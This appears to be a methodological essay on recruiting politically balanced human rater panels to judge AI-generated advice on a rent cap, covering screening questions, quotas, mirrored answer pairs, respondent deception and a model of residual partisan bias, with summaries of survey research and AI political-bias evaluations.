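Strength of opinion can mean either how far-reaching a measure a person wants or how firmly they hold to it. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, measured how far-reaching people's preferences were on twelve American issues. He wrote a seven-point scale of concrete policies for each issue. Points 3 and 5 were the usual Democratic and Republican positions, point 4 lay between them, and points 1, 2, 6 and 7 went further than the positions of nearly all politicians on that side. A scale for rent caps might run from freezing every rent in the city, through the present law, to abolishing existing limits on rent rises. A person could want a freeze without caring much about it, so officials would also have to ask each rater how important the issue is to them.

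### Raters in the middle

Some people won't fit on either side. One may have concluded that a cap is as likely to help as to harm, another may want a cap on large landlords only, and a third may never have considered the matter. The officials can leave such people out, treat them as a third group, or divide them evenly between the two sides.

Leaving out people with moderate views gives the clearest contrast, and Lord and colleagues did something similar when they kept 48 of their 151 students. But it fills the pool with the people whose prior views probably affect their ratings most, so the organizers have to rely more heavily on balancing to cancel that effect than if they had included moderates.

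A simple average is the same whether the officials keep a third group or divide it between the sides. Suppose 40 supporters give a page 8, 40 opponents give it 4, and 20 people in the middle give it 6. The average is 6 either way. But if the officials put ten people from the middle on each side, the supporters' average becomes 7.6 and the opponents' 4.4. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, so the officials would underestimate how much prior views affect the ratings.

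Keeping a separate group is usually better, because the officials can merge it with the sides later. The exception is people who have no opinion and don't want to form one, whose ratings may not be very informative about the page. To find them, the officials need to offer "no opinion" as an answer and then ask anyone who chooses it whether they lean either way. In the earlier example of ten supposedly neutral raters, the follow-up question might have identified the six who leaned towards the cap.

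Sometimes the middle group holds a distinct position and deserves to be a side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests a rule for deciding this, taken from work on proportional representation. If there is room for *k* positions in a population of *n* people, any like-minded group of at least *n* ÷ *k* should be guaranteed representation. In a city of 300,000 adults, 100,000 people who want a cap on large landlords only would qualify as a side if there were room for three positions, but not if there were room for only two. The rule ignores how good a group's arguments are, and the organisers must still decide how many positions there should be and how similar people must be to count as like-minded.

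### Why party is a poor guide to one issue

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that ordinary Americans' views on one policy did little to predict their views on another. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) cites later research suggesting that opinions fit together better now than in Converse's day, perhaps only among the people most interested in politics. But ordinary voters' opinions on different policies are still only weakly correlated, much less than politicians' opinions are.

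Broockman asked 515 people the same questions about two months apart and found that they had fairly lasting views on particular issues, which their views on other issues did little to predict. The average correlation between answers was 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different issues, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Careless answers can make people's views look unrelated even when they have consistent ideologies, but they should also have made the same-issue correlation about as weak as the correlation between different issues.

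These correlations give a rough idea of how often the officials would put people on the wrong side. If each issue divides the public evenly and opinions follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.13 means that someone's side on one issue predicts their side on another correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.56 means that someone's answer to a question predicts their answer to the same question two months later correctly about 69% of the time. A party label may work better than an answer on one unrelated issue, but the officials would do better still to ask about the cap.

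Party labels are often least accurate for the people pollsters call moderates. Someone who wants the government to seize empty homes and also wants to abolish inheritance tax gets a middling score on a left-right scale, although neither view is moderate. Broockman found that people with middling scores were no more likely than others to support moderate policies. On a typical issue, about 45% of the public chose a position beyond those of the two parties, and only 18% chose the one between them. If the officials recruited "moderates" as a neutral group, they might end up with several people who feel strongly about rents.

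Some researchers think most people with mixed answers really are centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, dispute an article that reached this conclusion. They argue that its method assumes a left-right scale describes a voter well unless the voter answers at random or belongs to one distinctive cluster. In their simulations, the method greatly overstates how many voters fit the scale. The dispute matters less to the officials than to political scientists, because both sides agree that many people give mixed answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, most participants gave mixed answers across just four issues.

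### Answers without a settled view behind them

Asking raters directly about the cap helps only if they have a view to report. Many people without a view answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two collections of human ratings that AI researchers use. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request to an AI system is. The researchers found pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

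The researchers found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms items were matched more loosely. The researchers compared seven pairs of requests from PluriHarms and judged one request more harmful than the other in four, so some of the differences in scores may be reasonable. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. PRISM's overall rate is presumably lower than its median because a few people who scored many pairs scored most of them consistently.

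Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including a rater who scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 14 cases they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, with a different consideration in mind each time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to an answer that took no side on whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

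The 57% share of non-attitudes applies to 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed, not to ratings in general. They sorted the cases by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so every inconsistency over routine content, such as a greeting, counted as a non-attitude. Questions involving values mostly produced opinions formed on the spot, which is probably the greater risk with a rent cap. A person might think of their own rent when answering on Monday, and on Thursday think of a friend who can't find a flat.

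Such people might do little harm if they split evenly between the two sides, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters in PluriHarms leaned one way. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. So the officials can't assume that people without settled views on rents will split evenly between supporting and opposing the cap. If most of them say yes to be agreeable, they will take up places on the supporters' side.

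Age, ideology and other characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the officials can't screen for it by recruiting certain kinds of people. They can ask about the cap twice, some days apart, with different wording. Someone who agrees that "the city should limit rents" and later agrees that "landlords should be free to set their own rents" probably has no settled view. Someone who supports the cap three times out of four may have a real but weak preference for it, and belongs among the mild supporters.

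Asking people the same question repeatedly won't reveal that they consistently understand it differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A tenant and a landlord could both tell the officials, every time, that fairness matters most in housing policy, when the tenant means protection from sudden rent rises and the landlord means being free to charge what a flat is worth. They would appear to share a value until the officials asked what each meant by fairness.

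### Asking before or after the advice

If the officials ask raters for their views after the raters have read the page, they may be measuring the effect of the page. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn that researchers often distort the results of sound experiments by grouping participants by something the experiment could have changed.

Suppose 50 supporters of the cap give a page in favour of it an average of 8, and 50 opponents give it an average of 4. Ten of the opponents find the page convincing, give it 7 and come to support the cap, while the other 40 give it an average of 3.25. If the officials recorded everyone's view beforehand, the midpoint between the two sides' averages is 6. If they ask afterwards, the ten converts count as supporters, so the supporters' average becomes 7.83, the opponents' falls to 3.25, and the midpoint drops to 5.54.

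The page loses nearly half a point because it persuaded people. A better page would win over more of its open-minded opponents and leave only the most hostile opposed. Guess and Coppock's participants moved towards the side the evidence favoured, so the officials should expect some raters to change their minds.

Asking beforehand has a drawback too, because the question can change how people respond to what follows. A landlord who has just told the officials that he opposes the cap may read the page as an opponent, with less curiosity than he otherwise would. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, note that several studies have found such priming effects, some of which last for weeks. They analyse the trade-off between the two kinds of error in three designs that differ in when researchers ask about people's views.

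For a balanced pool, it is probably better to ask raters their views before they read the page than after. If the question makes supporters more generous and opponents harsher by similar amounts, the changes roughly cancel in the average, though the gap between the sides looks larger. Asking afterwards puts some people on a different side from the one they started on, and equal numbers don't correct for that. The officials can reduce priming by asking about the cap some weeks earlier, among questions about schools, buses and parks. They can also ask half the raters well in advance and the other half just before reading, then compare the scores. If the two halves score the page similarly, the timing of the question matters little.

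### Raters on the wrong side

Whichever question the officials use, they will put some people on the wrong side. Whether they make these mistakes equally often on both sides matters most for the average.

Suppose a panel has 50 people recruited as supporters and 50 recruited as opponents. As in the earlier comparison of pools, each page deserves a 6, and a rater's true view adds or subtracts two points. If 10% of each group is misclassified, ten people are on the wrong side. Ten are also on the wrong side if 20% of the supposed supporters and none of the opponents are misclassified.

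| Errors | True supporters in the pool | True opponents in the pool | Average for the page in favour | Average for the page against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% on each side | 45 + 5 = 50 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% among supposed supporters only | 40 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

With errors of 10% on each side, the five opponents listed as supporters offset the five supporters listed as opponents, and the pool is still balanced. With one-sided errors, the pool has 60 opponents and 40 supporters, and a page against the cap scores 0.8 points higher than an equally good page in favour. In general, the average for a page in favour shifts by the size of the prior-agreement effect multiplied by the error rate among listed opponents minus the error rate among listed supporters, which here is 2 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.4.

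Errors that offset each other still make the gap between the two sides look smaller. Supposed supporters give the page in favour an average of 7.6 and supposed opponents 4.4, so the officials see a gap of 3.2 points when the true gap is 4. With the one-sided errors, the averages are 7.2 and 4.0, which is also a gap of 3.2, so the officials can't tell from the gap whether their pool is balanced.

Party labels could easily produce one-sided errors. If nearly all right-wing voters oppose the cap but one in five left-wing voters does too, sorting by party gives the pool in the last row of the table. The officials can check by asking a sample from each side about the cap directly, before anyone reads the advice, and comparing how many people in each sample are on the wrong side. If the difference is large, they should ask everyone. In this example, they would then move ten people to the opponents'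 side and need 20 more supporters to make the sides equal again.

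## Filling the pool and assigning the answers

Once the officials have a question that separates supporters of the cap from opponents, they can start recruiting. If they have collected 32 pages of advice on the cap from several AI systems and want ten people to rate each page, they could proceed in seven steps.

1. Write the sorting question. It describes the same policy as the pages and words both positions equally favourably, so that nobody can guess which answer the officials want.
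2. Screen candidates. The officials put the question to many more people than they need, mixed with questions on other subjects. They pay everyone who answers and invite raters some weeks later.
3. Set equal quotas. They accept 20 supporters and 20 opponents, closing each list when it is full instead of stopping at the first 40 people.
4. Assign every page to five supporters and five opponents. Each of the 40 raters then reads eight pages.
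5. Randomise the order in which each rater reads, so that no page always comes last, when people are tired, or straight after an especially bad one.
6. Hide which system wrote each page, including any telltale formatting.
7. Record who drops out, which side they were on and which page they were reading.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Raters stated their position on an issue before reading an answer about it, and didn't know which AI model had written the answer. The researchers also removed bold type and headings from the answers so that layout would be less likely to affect the ratings.

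### Quotas against random draws

Small panels picked at random are often unbalanced, even though random selection may seem fairer than fixing the numbers in advance. If the city is evenly divided on the cap, ten people drawn at random can fall on the two sides in 1,024 equally likely ways. Only 252 of these, about a quarter, give five on each side, and 352, about 34%, put at least seven people on the same side.

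If raters add 1.5 points to a page they agree with and subtract 1.5 from one they don't, a panel that by chance has seven supporters and three opponents raises the score of a page for the cap by (7 × 1.5 − 3 × 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.6 points. Over many random draws, the typical size of this error (its standard deviation) is 1.5 ÷ √10, or about 0.47 points. The same ten people would lower the score of a page against the cap by the same amount, so the error in the gap between the two pages is twice as large. With five people from each side, the gains and losses cancel, which removes this source of error.

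Raters also differ in ways unrelated to the cap, since some are generous and others harsh. If those differences also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the quotas halve the variance of the average. Ten raters chosen by quota then give as precise an average as twenty chosen at random.

A larger random sample reduces the effect of chance. With 1,000 raters, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05 points. But a larger sample produces a balanced panel only if the population is evenly divided. In the earlier example of a city where 70% want the cap, a random sample of any size tends to favour the page that supports the cap.

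The quotas also have to apply to each page. If the officials recruit 20 people from each side but assign ten of the 40 at random to each page, a page still has a 27% chance of a split of 7 to 3 or worse. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* assigned answers at random, which gave each of its 1,600 answers about 19 readers. This did little harm because the researchers averaged each side's ratings separately and combined ten prompts on each issue, so each type of answer had about 186 readers per issue. The officials have only ten readers per page, which is too few to rely on random assignment.

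### Mirrored pairs

A mirrored pair is two answers of matched quality and style that recommend opposite courses. The officials can give every rater such a pair, one page for the cap and one against, and measure how much each person's scores depend on the recommendation.

Suppose the page for the cap deserves 6.5 and the page against it deserves 6. A supporter gives them 8 and 4.5, a difference of 3.5 in favour of the page for the cap. An opponent gives them 5 and 7.5, a difference of −2.5. The average of the two differences is 0.5, which is the real gap in quality. The two differences are 6 points apart, and because each of the two raters' prior views affects both of their scores, the officials divide by four to get the prior-agreement effect of 1.5. This works only if the effect is equally strong on both sides. A rater who marks everything a point lower than other people doesn't change the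 result, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the missing point.

Lord and colleagues used the same idea when they gave each student one study that found deterrence and one that didn't. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* compared different readers instead, since each participant read only one answer per issue. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write an argument for each side in response to the same question, both in the same declarative tone and at most 150 words long. On an approval scale from 0 to 1, people on the conservative side of an issue rated their own side's argument 0.74 on average and the other side's 0.47. People on the liberal side rated theirs 0.75 and the other 0.48. The gap was 0.27 on both sides, or about one point on the five-point scale participants used.

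Two pages can match in length and tone without being equally good. The officials could use the same evidence in both pages and change only the weight given to each point, though a page that says the cap will slow building may then read as a weak case for the cap. Raters who see both pages may also guess the purpose and give similar scores to look fair, which would hide part of the effect. It should help to put several unrelated pages between the two, and to show the page for the cap first to half the raters on each side and second to the other half.

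### Balancing the questions instead of the people

AI companies have mostly tested for political bias by varying the question. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, sent AI models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair covered the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For example, one request might be for a persuasive essay in favour of a rent cap and the other for an essay against it. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

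An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers for even-handedness, scoring Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, itself at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. To check the grader, Anthropic had two other models regrade a sample of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

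The high agreement shows that the AI graders are consistent, but they could still share the same biases if they learned similar leanings from similar training text. There is some reason to worry about this, since the default answers that liberals preferred in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* included those of later models from both companies. A grader that leans towards rent caps might find the essay in favour better supported and report a tilt in a system that had put equal work into both essays. Balancing the questions doesn't remove the grader's lean from the score, but a balanced pool of raters is meant to cancel it.

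OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political slants ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

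OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. Among its older models, the worst bias scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. But OpenAI was evaluating its own models, with its own rules for ChatGPT as the standard of objectivity and its own model as the grader. Even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

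*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticises the companies' tests for leaving out human judgments and for treating every issue as a contest between liberals and conservatives. It also calls the methods proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions.

Automated tests are much cheaper than human panels. Having ten people rate both answers to each of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs would take 27,000 ratings for every model tested. For the officials, the main limit of automated tests is that they measure only whether a system treats two requests alike, so a system that wrote equally poor essays for and against the cap would pass. The minister asked one question and received one recommendation, so the officials still need people to judge how good it is.

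### Candidates who misstate their views

Some people will claim whatever view gets them into a paid study. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, measured this with a one-minute paid survey of 2,275 US adults. In a control group, where almost everyone qualified, 52.2% said they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months. The figure was 62% to 63% in groups where people needed to have received one to qualify, and 42% to 47% in groups where they needed not to have received one. The researchers estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of the people who didn't qualify had lied. Offering $20 instead of $5 did not increase lying.

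Lying at these rates distorts the pool much more when one side is rare. Suppose the officials advertise for opponents of the cap and 1,000 people reply. If half of them are really supporters, and supporters lie at the rates in the vaccine study, between 10% and 19% of those who qualify will be impostors. If only 100 of the 1,000 oppose the cap, the share rises to roughly half to two-thirds. If impostors took half the opponents' places, the supposedly balanced pool of 40 would contain 30 supporters and 10 opponents, and a page for the cap would gain 0.75 points.

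Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, found the same problem on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Participants misrepresented themselves to meet a study's stated requirements, and also requirements they had worked out from earlier rejections. The officials should therefore keep the requirement secret and stop rejected candidates from trying again. Paying everyone who answers the sorting question also removes most of the reason to lie.

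Researchers who recruit people with a particular skill or experience can ask for proof. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study that asked for Mechanical Turk workers who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 people started it, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot. Some of them may have qualified but not wanted to bother, though the number is still alarming. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) describes surveying 680 people, using questions that tested programming knowledge, to find ten programmers for a study. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) recommends screening in small rounds with targeted questions and checking for answers written by AI, which three candidates in one of its studies had submitted.

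The officials can't verify an opinion about rents with a screenshot, so they have to rely on consistency. In the 2022 survey, 33% of those who finished gave answers that contradicted their Prolific profiles. The officials would repeat the sorting question to find people without settled views, and this would also catch some impostors who have forgotten what they claimed. But it would flag honest people who have changed their minds too, so the officials should follow up on a contradiction before rejecting anyone. Screening this carefully takes many candidates. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) started with 650 to find 68 judges for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

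Other people don't care which side they are on and just want to finish quickly. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested ways of catching them for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in a survey of 11,114 people. Trap questions, such as whether the person had ever visited the International Space Station, flagged 18% of respondents. Removing these people cut the share who said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions from 7% to 1%. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a national voter file removed 64% of respondents and slightly increased the overall error, largely because many honest people had declined to give their details.

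Careless respondents don't divide evenly between the sides. Mercer found that they tended to say they had voted for the winner of the 2024 presidential election, so removing them shifted the poll towards the loser. To keep people who say yes to everything from counting as supporters of the cap, the officials can ask each candidate rater which of two statements is closer to their view. They should also remove careless candidates before filling the quotas, or one side may end up with fewer raters than the other.

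### When one side is scarce or leaves early

Pilot studies for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* attracted too many liberals, so the researchers set quotas of 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal, using political labels that participants had given Prolific earlier. The liberal and moderate places filled within a few days at $2.25 per participant, but the conservative places did not. The researchers then reopened the study to conservatives only and paid them $3.00. The higher pay probably attracted few people pretending to be conservative, because participants had chosen their labels before the study existed.

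If higher pay doesn't fill the places, the officials can average each side separately and give the two averages equal weight. This corrects the imbalance but makes the result less precise, because the smaller side's average comes from few people. If raters within each side vary by the same amount, the reweighted pool is as precise as a balanced pool whose size is 4 × supporters × opponents ÷ total raters.

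| Supporters | Opponents | Size of an equally precise balanced pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 96 |
| 80 | 20 | 64 |
| 90 | 10 | 36 |
| 95 | 5 | 19 |

A mild shortage of opponents barely reduces precision, so the officials needn't spend much to raise their number from 40 to 50. A severe shortage reduces precision a lot, and adding more supporters hardly helps. With ten opponents, even an unlimited number of supporters gives no more precision than a balanced pool of 40. In the pool of 90 supporters and 10 opponents, each opponent also counts nine times as much as each supporter, so one careless opponent can noticeably move the score. Reweighting is still better than dropping 80 supporters to leave ten people on each side.

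Weighting can't replace people who quit because of what they read. Suppose 50 supporters would give a page favoring the cap an average of 7.5 and 50 opponents would give it 4.5. The ten angriest opponents, who would have given it 2.5, quit before rating it. The other 40 average 5, so the midpoint between the sides rises from 6 to 6.25. Recruiting ten more opponents doesn't solve this if the angriest of them also leave. If supporters abandon pages against the cap at the same rate, both kinds of page gain equally and the comparison between them is still fair. The officials need to record drop-outs by side and by page to check whether this happens.

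Dropout may be a small problem in a short online study. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific, with roughly equal numbers of conservatives, moderates and liberals, and randomly assigned them to see supportive comments, opposing comments or neither. Completion rates were 99.2%, 99.0% and 99.7%, but an attention check had removed 23% of the 5,077 eligible people before the assignment. Raters who have to read eight pages of housing policy may be more likely to quit, especially if they dislike half of what they read.

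### Fields with few experts on one side

When the raters must be experts, money and time may not be enough to fill the pool. Suppose the country has only the 50 economists of the earlier example, five of whom support the cap. By the same formula, using all 50 with equal weight for each side gives the same precision as a balanced pool of 18.

The officials could relax the requirements for supporters of the cap and admit, say, campaigners who know housing policy but not economics. The two sides would then differ in expertise as well as opinion. If a page arguing for the cap misreads a study, the economists who oppose the cap will notice but the campaigners may not, and the officials will mistake the resulting difference in scores for the prior-agreement effect.

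The officials could instead have the same five supporters rate all 32 pages, which produces many more ratings but adds no people. If one of the five distrusts any page that cites foreign cities, that opinion will count for a tenth of every page's score. The officials can at least report how many people produced each side's average, so that the minister doesn't mistake 160 ratings from five economists for the views of 160 economists.

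## When averaging two opposing sides removes bias and when it does not

In most of the earlier examples, supporters and opponents of the rent cap favoured their own side by the same number of points. A simple model of a single score shows what happens to the average when the two amounts differ.

score = quality + leniency + (strength × side × direction) + noise

Quality is the score the page deserves. Leniency is how far above or below the average rater this rater scores every page. Side is +1 for a rater who supports the cap and −1 for one who opposes it. Direction is +1 for a page that recommends the cap and −1 for a page that recommends against it. Strength is the size, in points, of the rater's prior-agreement effect, and noise covers accidents such as a misread sentence.

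Side times direction is +1 when the rater agrees with the page and −1 when they disagree. For example, a supporter of the cap might have a strength of 1.5 and mark everything one point low. Ignoring noise, this rater gives a page that deserves 6 a score of 6 − 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 if it is for the cap and 6 − 1 − 1.5 = 3.5 if it is against it. A two-sided answer recommends nothing, so its direction is 0 and the rater's side does not affect its score. Questions with several lines of disagreement need a similar term for each line.

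### What averaging leaves behind

Noise shrinks as the pool grows. Leniency doesn't affect comparisons between pages if the same raters read them all. For a page in favour of the cap, the bias left in the average is

(share of supporters × their strength) − (share of opponents × their strength)

and for a page against the cap it is the same number with the sign reversed. In a balanced pool both shares are one half, so the residual bias is half the difference between the two sides' strengths. Two furious sides cancel as well as two mild ones, as long as they are equally furious.

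Suppose supporters have a strength of 1.5 and opponents a strength of 0.5, and both pages deserve a 6.

| Supporters in the pool | Average for the page in favour | Average for the page against |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The balanced pool leaves 0.5 points of bias on each page, so two equally good pages end up one point apart. To remove the bias, the officials would need a pool with 25% supporters, because 0.25 × 1.5 equals 0.75 × 0.5. In general, the share of supporters that cancels the bias is the opponents' strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

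The officials can't work out the two strengths from an ordinary mirrored pair. In the earlier example, a supporter gave the two pages 8 and 4.5 and an opponent gave them 5 and 7.5. If both raters have a strength of 1.5, the page for the cap is half a point better. But if the supporter's strength is 1.75 and the opponent's is 1.25, both pages deserve 6.25 and the model produces the same four scores. The officials can work out that the two strengths add up to 3, but not what each one is, so they can't tell a difference in strength from a difference in quality.

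To separate a real difference in quality from a difference in how strongly each side is biased, the officials need pages whose relative quality they already know. Lord and colleagues had such material because they attached each research method to both conclusions. The strength of each side's bias is half its gap in rated quality, so the supporters' gap of 3.1 points gives a strength of 1.55 and the opponents' gap of 1.8 gives 0.9. Averaging the two sides leaves half the difference between these strengths, 0.325, which raises one study's score and lowers the other's, producing the gap of 0.65 that remained after balancing. The officials could likewise write a report on a fictional city, reverse its findings in a second version, and use the scores to estimate each side's strength before the raters score the real pages. The estimate would be rough, because raters may react less strongly to a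 fictional city than to their own.

### Scales that run out and raters who ignore quality

The model puts no upper limit on scores, but a rating scale does. On a 7-point scale, suppose a page arguing for the cap deserves 6.5 and both sides have a strength of 1. Supporters would give it 7.5 but can only give 7, while opponents give it 5.5, so the balanced average is 6.25. A page that deserves 6 still averages 6, because supporters give it 7 and opponents give it 5. The better page's lead therefore shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25.

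A two-sided answer that deserves 6.4 still averages 6.4 and ranks above the better one-sided page. At the bottom of the scale, the error raises scores instead. A one-sided page that deserves 1.5 averages 1.75, because its opponents can't score it below 1. The officials can check for this problem by counting how many raters gave the highest or lowest score, and a wider scale with room at both ends would reduce it.

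The limits of a rating scale can also make two equally biased sides look unequal. *The Heart Trumps the Head* tested whether supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton revised their election forecasts more readily when new evidence favoured the candidate they wanted. Trump's supporters at first appeared much more biased. But 279 participants both wanted and expected Clinton to win, compared with 127 for Trump. Many of the people in these two groups were already certain of the result, so good news could not make them more confident. The researchers concluded that this limit explained the result, not a difference between the two camps.

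Some raters may judge a page only by its recommendation. Suppose every supporter gives 6 to any page for the cap and 2 to any page against it, and every opponent does the reverse. A balanced pool then gives every page an average of 4. The average has no bias, but the officials learn nothing from it because careful and careless pages get the same score.

Most raters probably respond to quality somewhat. If their scores reflect only a fifth of the real difference between pages, two pages that differ by 2 points in quality will differ by 0.4 points in average score. The officials can still detect this difference, but because it is a fifth as large, they need 25 times as many raters to measure it with the same certainty, or 250 per page instead of 10.

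Opponents may be better than supporters at noticing differences in quality between arguments. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) cites earlier experiments in which people were more sensitive to the quality of arguments for conclusions they didn't want than for conclusions they did. Suppose supporters notice 40% of the difference in quality between two pages arguing for the cap, and opponents notice all of it. A pool of supporters alone would record 40% of the difference, and a balanced pool would record 70%. The opponents would then offset the supporters' generosity and also supply information that the supporters miss.

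### Errors that both sides make

Averaging the two sides doesn't remove shared bias, which is an error both sides make in the same direction. Suppose tenants and landlords are both impressed by exact figures. According to one page, a rent cap would probably lower rents a little. According to another, it would lower them by 7.3%, a number with no source. The first page deserves a 7 and the second a 6. If every rater adds 1.5 points for the exact figure, the second page scores 7.5 and ranks above the better one. Recruiting more raters from both sides wouldn't change this.

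Both sides may also overlook the same thing. If neither supporters nor opponents think about people sleeping in hostels, neither will mark down a page that leaves them out. In the model, the officials would count this error as part of the page's quality, because they can't tell the two apart from the scores. To find shared errors, they need another check, such as putting a known mistake into a few pages and seeing whether either side notices.

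A whole population can lean one way on a subject. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked Germans to mark factual statements as true or false. The correct answer suited the left on some statements and the right on others. The statement that an electric car takes more energy to build than a petrol car is true, which suits critics of green policy. The statement that Germany's emissions per person are much lower than China's is false, which suits people who want faster action on the climate. The researchers converted each person's success rates on the two kinds of statement to a standard scale and subtracted one from the other.

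In the second of the two samples, 1,359 people chosen to match the population in voting, education, age and sex, the average score leaned left on climate and energy (−0.23) and right on crime and migration (+0.50). The first sample of 446 showed the same pattern. A panel that matches a country's party support can therefore still lean on a particular subject. But the size of the average lean depends partly on which statements were chosen. If the statements about crime that suited the right were easier, the sample would look right-leaning even if it wasn't.

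### Whether opposing sides are equally biased

Psychologists have mostly compared the strength of opposing biases in American liberals and conservatives. Ditto et al. pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 people and measured bias as a correlation, which is 0 when people rate information the same whether or not it suits their politics. The correlation averaged 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. They also calculated the difference between the sides within each study, on a scale where it is about half the gap between the two correlations and so corresponds to the residual bias in the model. This difference averaged 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero.

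That average is less reassuring for someone with a single question. Ditto et al. estimated that the true figure would lie between −0.175 and 0.175 in 95% of studies. At the edge of that range, one side might have a correlation of 0.42 and the other 0.07. If scores on a 10-point scale typically vary by about 2 points, the residual bias would be roughly 0.4 points, and two equally good pages with opposite recommendations would score about 0.8 points apart. With the average correlations, the residual bias would be about 0.02 points.

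Some individual studies in the analysis showed larger gaps between the two sides, in both directions. In Bullock's 2011 study of health-care policy, with 1,633 people, the correlation was 0.106 for liberals and 0.449 for conservatives. In a sample that MacCoun and Paletz asked about gun control, it was 0.270 for liberals and −0.248 for conservatives, so the conservatives gave higher ratings to information that suited liberals. Some of this spread is due to chance, especially in small samples. Ditto et al. tested whether the topic, the type of sample or the way researchers measured politics explained the rest, and found no significant effect, so the officials can't predict which way a question about rents would tilt.

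Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes and in ways that tended to hide differences between the two groups. They also argued that the effect isn't irrational, since people should judge new information in light of what they already believe, and that any sensible discussion of bias needs a standard of accuracy.

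In their 2019 reply, Ditto et al. said that most of the researchers had no stake in the comparison, and that a fair test has to use topics on which both sides have a motive to be biased. Baron and Jost's point about topics still matters for a balanced pool because, even if the 51 studies are a fair test of people, the officials have to deal with the rent cap and can't choose a topic that gives both sides an equal motive to be biased.

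In discussing rationality, Ditto et al. distinguish between judging a conclusion and judging the evidence for it. A landlord who doubts that a rent cap would leave construction unharmed may reasonably keep doubting it after reading a study that finds no harm, but his doubt is no reason to call the study badly done. The experiments in the analysis asked people to judge the information itself. In one, people decided whether an ambiguous mark on a ballot was a valid vote, and their answers depended on whether the mark was for their own candidate.

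This reply is strongest when readers can inspect the evidence. Suppose the landlord can't check the page's sources and thinks there is a 50% chance that its author is competent. Competent authors reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and incompetent ones half the time. If the page claims that building won't slow, and he thinks that claim is only 10% likely to be true, he should lower his estimate that the author is competent to 26%. A tenant who thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true should raise the same estimate to 62%. Both are reasoning correctly, but they reach opposite views of the same page. Ditto et al. accept that relying on prior views can be reasonable for people who know little about a subject.

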